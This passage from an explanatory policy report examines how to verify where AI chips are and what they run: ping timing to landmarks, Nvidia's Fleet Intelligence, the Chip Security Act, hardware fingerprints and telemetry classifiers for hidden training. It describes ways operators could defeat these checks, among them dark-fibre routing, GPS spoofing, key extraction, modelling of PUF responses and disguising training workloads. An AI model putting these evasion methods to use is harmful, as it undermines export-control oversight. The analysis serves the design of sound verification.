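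Some researchers have tried to recover the precision without losing the security. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) adds signatures and hash functions (which give data a short fingerprint that changes if the data is altered) to internet timing tools, then checks whether the resulting distances are geometrically consistent. It is designed to work even if a large fraction of participants break the protocol in any way they choose. This matters if a rival government runs some of the landmarks, as could happen under a treaty.

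The same choice between precision and security determines how much a private cable can help an operator hide a chip's location. Real internet traffic is much slower than light in fibre, so a verifier that calibrates on typical speeds gets more precise estimates but is easier to fool. Suppose messages in the region usually cover 100 kilometres a millisecond, half the speed of light in fibre. The verifier would then take a 20-millisecond round trip from Singapore to mean that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. An operator in Hainan with a nearly straight private line could achieve almost exactly that time and would pass. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns about this use of dark fibre, which is installed cable that carries no public traffic and so has no congestion. A verifier that assumed the speed of light in a vacuum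 would set the limit at 3,000 kilometres and treat the reply as inconclusive.

This check assumes that the key stays inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an adversary with physical access might extract it. A copy of the key on a computer in Singapore would then answer as quickly as a chip there, and the timing would show only where the copy was. They propose identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key.

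### Satellite positioning and its weakness

Satellite positioning is weaker evidence than reply timing against a dishonest operator, even though a satellite receiver is accurate to a few metres and timing a reply may leave a circle hundreds of kilometres wide. Satellites broadcast to everyone, their signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, and ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no signature. A small transmitter next to the receiver can drown them out with false signals, and IAPS puts the cost of doing this at as little as about $200. The receiver also calculates and reports its own position, so the operator can interfere with the report before it leaves the building. In data centres, satellite signals may not get through the roof.

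IAPS compared three families of methods and found that the more precise ones were the less secure:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own report, for example from GPS | About 3 to 100 metres | Cheap to forge, unreliable indoors |
| Nearby radio transmitters or network addresses | About 50 to 500 metres | Relies on insecure public systems, usually needs an antenna |
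| Reply times to landmarks | About 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Imprecise, needs many well-placed landmarks |

IAPS thinks the first two would be enough for an operator who is very worried about getting caught, such as a company under close supervision, but not for one with a moderate or strong motive to cheat.

A device can sign the position it reports, but if its satellite receiver has been fooled, it would sign the wrong coordinates. The Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for signed device reports, has a field for latitude, longitude and margin of error. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in 2025. The signature protects the entry on its way to the verifier. A signed position could still be useful alongside a timed reply, because it gives the verifier a precise claim to test against the circle set by the reply time.

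### The case for timing and the cost of the alternatives

IAPS distinguished two problems that discussions of chip tracking often treat as one. The general problem is to find out where any chip is. Solving it would let a regulator notice, for example, a large cluster forming in an unexpected region, but IAPS thought that several issues needed more work first. The narrower anti-smuggling problem is to show that a chip is not in a restricted country, which often requires precision of only a few hundred kilometres. IAPS considered a solution to this problem worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

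The paper's main finding was that software could probably verify a chip's location without new hardware, for less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. It illustrated the method with real ping data for Japan and China. According to the paper, moderately or highly capable adversaries could still manipulate the results, but most others would not try, especially if a central registry recorded the owner and declared location of every chip. A regulator with such a registry can also notice that a chip may have moved when its usual reply times suddenly change. A new network connection can have the same effect, so the change is only a reason to investigate.

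In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares the method with others. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Feldgoise about the findings. The CSET team judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Repeatability matters because a chip can be moved after its location has been checked.

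The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five categories of methods for verifying a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite positioning, methods that use the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification, which times a chip's replies. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four of CSET's criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, initially let companies use any method that met all four criteria.

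The team then simulated the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect in more than 10 million scenarios, each with a different combination of assumptions. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. One reason is probably that an automated message costs almost nothing to send again, while an inspector has to travel to every site. The simulations do not provide a measured detection rate, because smugglers have not yet had to respond to such a system, and nobody knows how many of them would defeat it.

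CSET also found serious limits. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal in fibre makes that round trip in a third of a millisecond, so a slight router delay is enough to blur the location estimate. The method can't reliably tell nearby data centres apart, and it can't show who is using a chip.

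CSET claims only that the method would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The amount of smuggling is also uncertain. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and one estimate puts the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at over 450,000.

Many of the leads would come from chips that don't respond, since a smuggler can keep a chip off the network. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips at a site in Malaysia. If 9,600 respond quickly enough, 100 respond too slowly and 300 don't respond at all, the verifier hasn't confirmed where the last 400 are. Some may have poor connections, be broken or still be in boxes. But an inspector can ask to see those 400 chips by serial number instead of picking at random from all 10,000.

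*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using timed replies first, then a video call or a visit when something looks wrong. It notes that timed replies offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler may divert chips at that stage, before anyone has switched them on. An operator can also fake a video call by staging the scene or generating it with AI.

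### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this. Nvidia first presented it as a way for data-centre operators to keep their GPUs healthy. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it could read information from their machines but not change anything on them. In the same announcement, Nvidia said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

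The service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. According to Nvidia's technical description, a customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings such as power, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. On the newest chips it also collects measurements of the chip's configuration, which the chip signs with its own certificate. An Nvidia server compares these with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, once a day or on request. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

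The technical description gives little information about location. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location where the customer enrolled them. The operator declares these zones, so a verifier who distrusts the operator would learn nothing from them. Based on this description, the product belongs in CSET's category of inventory tools, which failed the security criterion.

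Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, citing Reuters, says Nvidia's software estimates which country a chip is in from the chip's signed reports and from network delays in its exchanges with Nvidia's servers. That would make it a form of ping-based verification in which Nvidia owns the landmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted at the time that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could find a chip's physical location.

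In a press release of 30 November 2026, Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far. Nvidia will require it for "neocloud" providers (firms that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Voltgrid News points out that the release gives no start date, no list of chip models and no consequences for a provider that refuses.

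The requirement matters more than the number of chips covered, because a smuggler would not install a voluntary tool. The age of the chips also matters, because Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but supports signed reports only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Without a signature, a quick reply can't be tied to a particular chip, and checks on the H100s already in use would depend on software that the operator administers.

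### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia made its announcement while Congress was deciding whether to make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require the most powerful AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular location checks made by contacting a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the security requirement.

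The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Its definition of a chip security mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Rehman counts about four permitted options and any one would be enough. Commerce could therefore accept periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination without requiring a ping.

Commerce would have up to a year after the law took effect to require a mechanism on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. This duty would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the techniques would have to be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Rehman objects that a year is too long, though Commerce could act sooner.

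The second phrase makes the dispute about feasibility legally important. Commerce can require timed replies if they count as feasible on the day the law takes effect. Otherwise, it may have to rely on audits instead, even if the technology matures a few months later. A tool that already runs on 100,000 GPUs would be obvious evidence for Commerce to consider.

Supporters have tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In June 2026, Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, filed a chip security amendment to the House bill (Huizenga 2026). It opens with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them. It covers chips that someone has illegally "diverted or accessed", so it also applies to remote use.

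*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reproduces a July article reporting that the Senate manager's amendment to the defence bill, a package of agreed changes, would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signalled support for a group of chip export bills that committee members wanted in the defence package. Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no final text of the defence bill, so it was still uncertain whether it would include the Act.

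### Objections to compulsory checks

The chip industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "untested" and potentially infeasible. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Representative Foster gave a contrary account of what Nvidia had said in private. He recalled its representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account.

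This account is one politician's memory of private conversations, and that politician sponsored the bill. It is consistent with the IAPS finding that software would be enough, and with Nvidia's later decision to make its own tool compulsory for some customers. But the two sides may mean different things by "feasible". Nvidia can evidently collect signed reports from many chips and time their replies. The system's ability to withstand a well-funded smuggler with the chip on a laboratory bench is much less certain and still untested.

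A second objection concerns privacy and security. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." On this view, a channel that lets an outsider contact every chip might become a way to spy on customers or shut down their chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the text rules this out, because it may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The bill also makes companies responsible for verifying locations.

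The worry has some basis, because proposals for location checks have included such a switch. IAPS lists "region locking", which disables a chip or limits its performance when its location can't be confirmed, among the actions that regulators could take. The March bill would not require this, but a later law could add it to a system that already exists. Foreign buyers have to judge what future American governments may do as well as what the current bill allows. CSIS raises the same concern when it asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

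A ping intrudes on privacy less than Fleet Intelligence does. The timed, signed reply reveals which chip answered and the farthest away it could be, but nothing about the work the chip is doing. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power use and utilisation, so an operator worried about trade secrets has more reason to object to that data than to the location check.

Another objection, which the Megaspeed case illustrates, is that a chip's location reveals too little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a server in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale.

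Supporters of location checks can reply that remote use and smuggling are separate problems that need separate remedies, and that Commerce now has rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide. The value of location checks then depends on how much of China's computing supply comes from smuggled chips and how much is rented remotely. If pings made smuggling expensive, some buyers would presumably switch to renting, so the checks would reduce China's total supply by less than the capacity of the chips they kept out.

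## Identifying a chip by its physical variation

A reading of a chip's work, like a timed reply, means little unless the verifier knows which chip produced it. Suppose a register lists 1,000 chips, and the operator shows an inspector the same 500 twice under different serial numbers. Every power reading may be accurate, but none would come from the other 500 chips, which could be running any workload.

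Tee and Happel propose using a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. The fingerprint is the set of small manufacturing differences that distinguishes one chip from others of the same model.

### How chips of one model differ

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold. No factory can make billions of transistors exactly alike, so the threshold varies slightly from one to the next. A transistor with a lower threshold switches faster but leaks more current when off. *ClusterBench* (2026), which presents tests for computing clusters, notes that such variation affects both a chip's maximum clock speed and how much current it leaks.

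These differences affect performance because a GPU lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) compared two older Nvidia data-centre chips, both V100s, multiplying matrices at the same temperature. Both drew close to their limit of 300 watts, but one ran at about 1,327 megahertz and the other at 1,440, and their performance differed by 8%.

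On most of the five large clusters in that study, identical GPUs differed by 7% to 9% on this task, but on one they differed by 22% when training an image-recognition network. Repeat runs on a single GPU usually varied much less, and slow GPUs tended to stay slow. The median variation between repeat runs was 0.12% on Summit, a supercomputer with 27,648 GPUs, though it reached 6.06% on a cluster of AMD chips.

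Later measurements found similar or larger gaps. Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, found that the fastest of 128 Nvidia L40s ran a language model 27.7% faster than the slowest. Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, tested more than 20,000 GPUs at Meta. Depending on the hardware and the test, the GPUs differed from one another by 1.64% to 14.04%, and a typical GPU varied by 0.98% to 6.46% over 1,000 repeats.

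Speed alone is a poor way to identify a chip. If the speeds of Summit's GPUs spanned a range of 8% and a verifier could detect differences of 0.12%, it could distinguish about 67 speeds, and on average about 400 GPUs would share each one. The operator can also change a chip's speed by altering its cooling or power limit. A useful fingerprint therefore has to combine many small measurements.

### From variation to identity

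A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that identifies a chip by its physical variation. The easiest kind to understand uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in two halves, each of which drives the other to the opposite value. When the power comes on, tiny differences between the transistors determine whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1. Most cells start with the same value every time, and the overall pattern differs from chip to chip.

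The process begins with enrolment. Someone the verifier trusts reads the pattern while the chip is still in safe hands and stores it as the reference. Later the verifier sends a challenge, which in this case is a request for the start-up state of a certain block of memory. The chip returns its response, and the verifier counts the bits that differ from the reference. The fraction that differ is called the fractional Hamming distance:

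distance = number of differing bits / total number of bits

Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, compared SRAM readings from 16 small Arduino circuit boards, using one kilobyte (8,192 bits) from each. A board's later readings differed from its own reference by 2.49% on average, or about 204 bits. Readings from two different boards differed by 46.8%, or about 3,830 bits. A verifier who accepted any reading that differed from the reference by less than 25%, or 2,048 bits, would have accepted every genuine board and rejected every substitute.

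Two perfectly random patterns would differ in half their bits. The patterns from these boards differed in fewer because 62.7% of their cells started as 1. Two unrelated patterns with that bias should differ in 2 × 0.627 × 0.373 = 46.8% of their bits, which is what the researchers found.

A verifier that compares patterns directly can tolerate a few wrong bits. Many products instead turn the pattern into a cryptographic key, and one wrong bit makes a key useless. They therefore use a fuzzy extractor, which stores some extra "helper data" at enrolment and uses it later to correct errors. In a very simple version, five cells protect one secret bit. Suppose the secret bit is 1:

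| Step | Five cells |
|---|---|
| Reference pattern at enrolment | 1 0 1 1 0 |
| The secret bit, written five times | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Helper data: 1 wherever those two rows differ | 0 1 0 0 1 |
| Later reading, in which the third cell has flipped | 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Result: 1 wherever the reading and helper data differ | 1 1 0 1 1 |

Four of the five results are 1, so the chip recovers the secret bit despite the error. A different chip that started as 0 1 1 0 0 would get 0 0 1 0 1 and recover a 0 instead. With a 128-bit key, a different chip would get about half the bits wrong.

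Someone who steals the helper data learns nothing about the secret if cells start as 0 and 1 equally often. A bias like that of the Arduino boards would leak some information, so designers add a step to remove the bias. Practical designs also use more efficient codes than fivefold repetition. According to Wang and colleagues, such codes can tolerate up to 25% wrong bits. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes a more lightweight design that selects reliable cells and then corrects at most one error.

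A drawback of using memory start-up patterns for remote checks is that each block produces only one pattern, which an operator could record and replay indefinitely. The memory must also lose power completely before it can produce the pattern again, which is awkward while the machine is training a model. For GPUs, researchers have mostly measured timing instead.

### Telling identical GPUs apart

A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) wrote a web-page script that gave one processor a slow calculation and the rest a trivial one, so the time for the whole job depended on which processor was chosen. Repeating this for different processors produced a list of times. They then trained a classifier to identify which computer each list came from.

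The researchers tested 88 devices in nine groups of nominally identical hardware. Among ten PCs with the same Nvidia graphics card, the classifier identified the right one 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Among 23 PCs with the same Intel processor, its best result was 63.7%, compared with 4.3% for guessing. To check that the signal came from the chip, the researchers swapped the hard drives of two PCs, and the classifier's labels did not change. When they swapped the processors, which had built-in GPUs, the labels switched too.

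The method did much worse on volunteers' computers. Given one earlier set of measurements from each device, it identified the right device 5.44% of the time. That is about a hundred times better than guessing, but far too unreliable to support an accusation.

Tee and Happel fingerprint data-centre GPUs by making their cores race to update a shared counter. Each core waits for a short, varying delay, then reads the counter and adds one to it. The number it reads gives its place in the order, which depends partly on tiny differences in timing. The fingerprint is the list of these numbers over many rounds. The verifier chooses a number called a seed, which sets the delays, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record responses to many seeds before selling the chip, and the verifier would later send one of those seeds that had not yet been used, which serves the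 same purpose as the fresh random number in a ping.

They tried this on 24 rented H200s, a successor to the H100, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. They used eight runs as the enrolment record and matched the other two against it. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs did so every time. With so few chips tested, the true accuracy of the paired method could be as low as 98.5%. At a site with 10,000 chips, a 1.5% error rate would misidentify 150 honest ones. A larger register would also contain more chips that happen to look alike, so the verifier would probably need more runs of each.

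Another fingerprint is the time each core takes to fetch data from the GPU's shared cache. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, found that this time ranges from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on where the core and the data are on the chip. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the individual cores' times typically differed between them by about 12 cycles, over a thousand times the measurement noise. A classifier told the chips apart every time.

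Two chips are too few to show how many distinct fingerprints exist. Alpay and Başaran think the differences probably come from both manufacturing variation and each chip's disabled cores, since an L40 uses only 142 of the 144 cores in its design. There are at most 10,296 ways to choose which two cores are disabled, so if the disabled cores caused most of the pattern, many L40s would share a fingerprint. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports similarly stable patterns on two newer Blackwell GPUs, but these were different products, so the test could not show whether the method can tell apart chips of the same model.

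Some fingerprints identify only a chip's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic, which depend on its design and software. This could expose an operator who substitutes a different type of chip, but would not detect a swap between two H200s.

### Drift, modelling and cloning

As a chip ages, a cell that holds the same value for a long time wears the transistor that is switched on, which gradually weakens the imbalance that decided the cell's starting state. Wang and colleagues switched each of their boards on and off about 11 million times over two years. The average difference from the original reference rose from 2.49% to 2.97%, or from about 204 bits to 243, still far below the 2,048 in the example above.

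Temperature had a larger effect in Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*. They took reference readings from two closely related types of microcontroller at 25 °C and read them again at 50 °C. The average difference from the reference rose from 3.87% to 5.35% on one type and from 4.24% to 7.72% on the other, with a worst reading of 11.4%. Error correction can handle this, but a manufacturer would need to test each chip design separately.

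GPU timing fingerprints look more fragile. When Laor and colleagues trained their classifier on one group of PCs and then restarted the machines, it was right only 50.3% of the time. Some PCs kept a stable fingerprint while others changed at every restart. A browser update cut accuracy from about 90% to 60%. The cache times that Alpay and Başaran measured barely moved during an hour at full load, but a classifier they trained on an idle chip to recognise individual cores was right only 8.5% of the time under load. Training it under load restored accuracy to 91.4%.

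Tee and Happel have not yet established whether their chip fingerprints survive transport, power cycling and changes in temperature. If a restart can change a fingerprint, a mismatch could mean that someone swapped the chip or only that someone restarted it, which is a problem for honest operators as well as for security.

A dishonest operator might also learn to predict the responses. In an arbiter PUF, a well-studied design, two signals race along paths that the challenge selects, and the response is 1 or 0 depending on which arrives first. *An Attack Resilient PUF-based Authentication Mechanism for Distributed Systems* (2022) explains that an attacker who intercepts enough challenges and responses can train a model to imitate the circuit. According to *PA-PUF* (2022), researchers have efficiently modeled nearly all delay-based PUFs this way.

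The race on a GPU is much more complicated, which may make it harder to model. But the operator has the chip and can run the function any number of times, whereas an eavesdropper sees only the exchanges it intercepts. Fresh seeds stop an operator from replaying old answers, but not from using a model that works for any seed. Tee and Happel expect that establishing the security of their function would take several rounds of attack and redesign. They suggest keeping many different fingerprinting functions in reserve, so that an operator who had defeated the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check.

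The time a chip takes to prepare its answer causes error in a signed ping, and much more with a fingerprint. Each run on the H200 took about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made the function 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometres of fibre. A shorter function reduces this error. A prototype by Laor and colleagues identified PCs with 98% accuracy and ran in 150 milliseconds, so saving 1% of that time would hide only about 150 kilometres.

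Physically cloning a chip is harder than modeling it in software. "Unclonable" means that a factory cannot deliberately make a second chip with the same random variations, but someone could still alter an existing chip to match. In 2013, researchers used a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild a chip's wiring, to make one microcontroller's memory start up like another's. Doing the same to the timing of a whole GPU would presumably be far more difficult, and a software model that gave the right answers would serve the operator just as well.

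### A fingerprint or a stored key

A signature made with a stored key is either valid or invalid, regardless of the number of chips or their temperature. But a valid signature proves only that the responder has the key, which may be a copy.

A matching fingerprint is statistical evidence that the responder behaves like the enrolled chip. The chip stores no key to extract, but the verifier has to protect its register of seeds and expected responses, because an operator with a copy could look up the answers. Some products combine fingerprints with keys by deriving a key from the memory's start-up pattern, so that the key need not remain on the chip when the power is off. Someone who copied that key while the chip was running could still use it elsewhere.

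The verifier could check both a chip's key and its timing fingerprint. An operator who extracted the key would then also have to imitate the chip's timing, but the second check would help only if the fingerprint were reliable enough for the verifier to act on a mismatch.

A fingerprint's value as evidence also depends on when the chip is enrolled. A manufacturer can measure new chips before selling them, but many H100s are already in operators' hands. If an inspector enrols one of those now, a later match would be evidence that the same chip is still there, but not that it is the chip originally sold under that serial number, because the operator could have swapped it before enrolment.

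## Recognising training from the chip's own counters

Once a verifier has identified a chip, the easiest evidence to collect about what the chip is doing comes from the chip itself. Nvidia GPUs constantly measure their power, temperature and activity, mainly so that owners can spot faults. Researchers have tested whether these on-chip counters reveal training, even when someone tries to disguise it. Detection rates are high in most of the tests, which assume that the operator has not falsified the counters.

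### Nine readings and the pattern in them

Any program on the server can get the readings from NVML, Nvidia's management library. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which they presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2026, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari collected nine of them once a second:

| Reading | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time the chip is running any program |
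| Memory utilisation | Share of time the chip is reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used | Amount of the chip's memory that programs occupy |
| Power draw | Watts |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius |
| Core clock | Speed of the chip's processors |
| Memory clock | Speed of its memory |
| Data sent | Traffic from the chip to the rest of the server |
| Data received | Traffic from the rest of the server to the chip |

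The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a passage uses about three times as much energy as running it through the model once. Rahman and Tajdari regard this extra energy use as something no disguise can remove. An operator can spread the energy over a longer time or train on less text, but can't update the weights without using extra energy. This doesn't give the verifier a simple test, though, because the verifier doesn't know how much text the chip has processed, and training on one batch uses about as much energy as processing three batches of prompts.

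The level of activity is also a poor guide. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work, chosen as difficult cases, on an H100 and measured how many operations the chip performed for each byte it fetched from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range for training. Processing long prompts was especially close to training.

The classifier therefore also needs data on how the readings change over time. A training program repeats the same steps for hours and holds a fairly constant amount of data in memory, whereas a chatbot's workload varies with the requests it receives. Detecting a repeating pattern takes more than two readings per cycle, so one reading a second can show the iteration cadence only if each iteration lasts longer than two seconds. When iterations are shorter, the classifier has to rely on slower patterns, such as the change from one pass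 through the training data to the next.

### How a random forest reaches a verdict

The raw material is a window of readings, usually 30 seconds long. It contains 30 values of each of the nine readings, or 270 numbers. Rahman and Tajdari summarise these as 166 features. Most are ordinary statistics, such as the average, the maximum and the spread of each reading. Others measure rhythm through autocorrelation, which compares a reading with itself a few seconds later. If P(t) is the power at second t and P̄ is the average over the window, the autocorrelation at a delay of k seconds is:

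ρ(k) = Σ [P(t) − P̄] [P(t+k) − P̄] / Σ [P(t) − P̄]²

A load that repeats every five seconds has a high value at k = 5, because each peak lines up with the peak five seconds later. An irregular load has a value near zero. The study used delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds for power, utilisation and memory.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the five-second autocorrelation of power is above 0.6, and ends with a label of "training" or "not training". Each tree is built from a different random sample of windows whose true category is known, and each test must use one of about 13 features selected at random for that test. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and combining their labels cancels many of them out. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees. If 300 of them output "training", the window would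 score about 0.75, and the verifier would raise an alarm if that was above its threshold.

Logistic regression, a simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the features, was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the forest. The difference suggests that combinations of features matter, such as a steady memory level together with a particular rhythm in power.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari classify work in two steps. One forest uses all 166 features to separate AI work from everything else. A second forest then classifies the AI work as training or not, without using the absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so an operator can't evade detection just by matching the levels typical of inference.

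### Results on undisguised and familiar work

The study covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the H100, H200 and B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The average run used only about five minutes of GPU time.

On runs not used to train it, the forest classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It missed 1.1% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of permitted ones. Accuracy was almost as high with five-second windows, at 98.15%. These figures include disguised runs, but the forest could have been trained on other runs that used the same disguise.

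In the test, 62% of the runs were training, so most alarms were correct. If only 1% of a site's windows contained hidden training, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A verifier could still look for chips that set off alarms unusually often, as long as no permitted workload keeps triggering the detector. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference servers that handle many users at once, which do much of the permitted work at a commercial AI data centre. The detector's false-alarm rate on these servers could be quite different.

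The classifier also transferred well to new hardware. Trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, with each model held out in turn, it identified undisguised work perfectly on eight of the nine and at least 99.4% of the time on the B200. The held-out model ran programs from the same catalogue as the others, so this tested unfamiliar hardware more than unfamiliar work. Withholding one undisguised program at a time gave an average accuracy of 97.6%.

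Classifiers trained on a single GPU model gave worse results. Accuracy stayed above 90% when a classifier trained on one data-centre chip was applied to another, but often fell below 50% when a classifier trained on a consumer card was applied to a data-centre chip. A verifier would need examples from several models of data-centre GPU.

### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both attacker and defender. In each round, they designed disguises to defeat the current classifier, then retrained it on examples of those disguises. In the fifth round, the attacker had white-box access, meaning it could examine the classifier's internal workings.

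Retraining always worked on disguises the classifier had seen, raising detection to 100%. A real operator could invent a new one, so Rahman and Tajdari also withheld one family of disguises at a time and retrained on the rest. The ranges below cover different disguises within each class:

| Round | Class of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining without that family |
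|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Presenting training as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the disguise over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box attacks | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The average for withheld disguises was 95.2% without the white-box attacks and 92.2% with them. Five of the 20 families were below 90%. The lowest, at 42.6%, was a white-box disguise for light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small part of an existing model.

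The result for several GPUs matters most for limits on large models, which nobody can train on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this result to the heavy traffic between GPUs during training. None of the nine readings measures the fast links that carry most of this traffic, so the classifier must detect it through its effects on power, utilisation or other readings. Their largest machines had eight GPUs and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters (weights), so the result may not hold for a cluster of thousands.

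A detection rate of 43% per window may be enough if the verifier keeps watching. In an hour of 120 windows, a chip running disguised training would trigger about 51 alarms, compared with about four from a typical permitted chip. But the 43% is an average over three variants of the disguise. If the classifier almost always misses one of them, watching for longer won't help much against that variant.

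Rahman and Tajdari liken white-box access to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. They have released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, so a regulator that used it unchanged would give every operator white-box access. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, identifies a more general weakness, which is that such a classifier learns only the disguises the verifier anticipates. Kimpson's alternative uses a probe outside the chip to learn what permitted work looks like, and flags everything else.

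Disguising training also costs money, because an operator who trains on each chip for only a tenth of the time needs ten times as many chips to finish on the same date. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes padding training with idle time or other work uneconomic for the largest models. Their argument is strongest for idle time. A company with a large inference business loses less by mixing in some training, because customers pay for the rest of the work.

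The disguises all used PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, and an attacker who wrote lower-level GPU code might disguise training better. The undisguised training runs also did not include reinforcement learning, where a window recorded while the model generates answers would probably look like inference.

### Reading more detailed counters

More detailed readings might make workloads harder to disguise, but would slow them down. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nvidia's profiling software to check a language model's size while it runs. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave reads 24 counters for each small program the GPU runs, and identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. They put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes.

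Wave checks a declared limit on model size rather than looking for training, so its accuracy isn't comparable with the random forest's 98.2%. The code in sept-usc's *Wave*, the project's public repository, searches for a model that would exceed the declared limit and still account for the counter values. If it finds one, the declaration is in doubt. The tests include false limits, such as a declared maximum 25% below the model's true size, and true ones, such as a maximum 25% above it.

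A verifier could use a check like this on occasional samples of declared work, where a long delay matters less, but it would be far too slow to run all the time.

### How accurate the power counter is

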